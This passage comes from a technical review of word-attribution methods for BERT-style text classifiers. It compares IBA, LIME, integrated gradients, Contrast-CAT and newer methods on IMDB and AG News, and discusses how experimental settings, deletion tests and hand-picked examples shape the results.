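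Some of IBA's large lead on IMDB may be due to the settings used for the other methods. To save memory, Jiang and colleagues gave LIME only 100 altered copies of each text. LIME estimates one weight per word, and 100 copies can't determine the weights for a review of more than 200 words. That number is better suited to a 32-word AG News story, and on AG News LIME did slightly better than IBA. They ran integrated gradients with ten steps, fewer than the 20 to 300 that the method's designers recommend.

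IBA's settings may also suit IMDB better than AG News, because Jiang and colleagues compared layers using IMDB reviews. A layer other than the ninth might have worked better on AG News. Results from Ge and colleagues suggest that the best layers differ between the two datasets. On IMDB, accuracy was 92.3% when their mask used only BERT's lowest four layers and 91.7% when it used only the top four. On AG News, it was 92.7% with the lowest four and 93.7% with the top four. These differences are small and come from a different method, so they don't show which layer would be best for IBA.

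The texts probably matter too. Deleting 11% of the words removes about 29 words on IMDB, enough to take out most of the praise in many reviews, but only three or four on AG News. The sports story in the examples from Ge and colleagues contains "athens", "beach", "volleyball", "2004" and "olympics" in its first dozen words, so its topic would still be clear after several deletions. Accuracy has more room to fall on AG News, in principle to about 25% with four labels instead of 50% with two, yet the falls are tiny. When every method scores close to random deletion, the test can't show much about which one finds the right words.

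### Newer comparisons

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the comparison between VMASK and IBA. Newer papers mostly test other methods on the same datasets, and they also find different results on IMDB and AG News.

*Generalized Attention Flow* (2025) proposes several methods that trace how information passes through a transformer. In its comparisons, integrated gradients were among the best methods on IMDB, but a method based on the gradients of attention weights replaced them among the best on AG News. *DeepFaith* (2025) introduces a method that beat every competitor in both of its IMDB tests but only matched the best one on AG News. So methods commonly have a clear lead on long film reviews and little or none on short news stories, and IBA's weak result on AG News isn't necessarily specific to IBA.

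In *Contrast-CAT*, Han, Lee and Lee (2025) compared a new method with eleven existing ones, which did not include VMASK or IBA. They used IMDB, Yelp, SST-2 and Amazon reviews, but not news or Subj. Their method aims to remove whatever a text has in common with texts that have other labels. For each word, it takes the difference between the activations and those from texts for which the classifier gives the label a probability below 0.001. It multiplies this difference by the gradient and by the attention the word receives, then adds up the results over all of BERT's layers.

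Han and colleagues' method had an average AOPC 1.3 times that of the best competitor. But it makes many sets of scores for each text, runs a deletion test on each set, and discards those for which deletion doesn't lower the probability much. It therefore chooses its scores using the same kind of test that later measures its success. Comparing each text with others probably helps as well, since the results were worst when the comparison texts had the same label as the original.

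Papers still rely on a few examples to show that the selected words make sense. For the sentence "rare birds have more than enough charm to make it memorable", Han and colleagues point out that a competing method ranked "to" highest. Their own method ranked "enough" and "charm" highest, which seems better, but it also highlighted "than" and "make".

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) highlights the top 10% of tokens in its examples. For a positive review, its method highlights "engrossing" and "never boring". For a long negative IMDB review, the main figure shows only the sentence with the decisive phrase, so readers can't see what the method highlighted in the other sentences. In a review of average length, the top 10% would be about 27 words.

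Examples can also show words that look like shortcuts. In *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (2026), a RoBERTa classifier's highest scores on tweets fell on @mentions, numbers and abbreviations. In one example, the classifier called a positive tweet negative, and extra training to discourage reliance on such words corrected the mistake, which suggests that the training helped. But the original classifier may not have been judging tweets by the names in them, because the scores come from the network's last layer, where the position of an @mention may contain information from the whole tweet.
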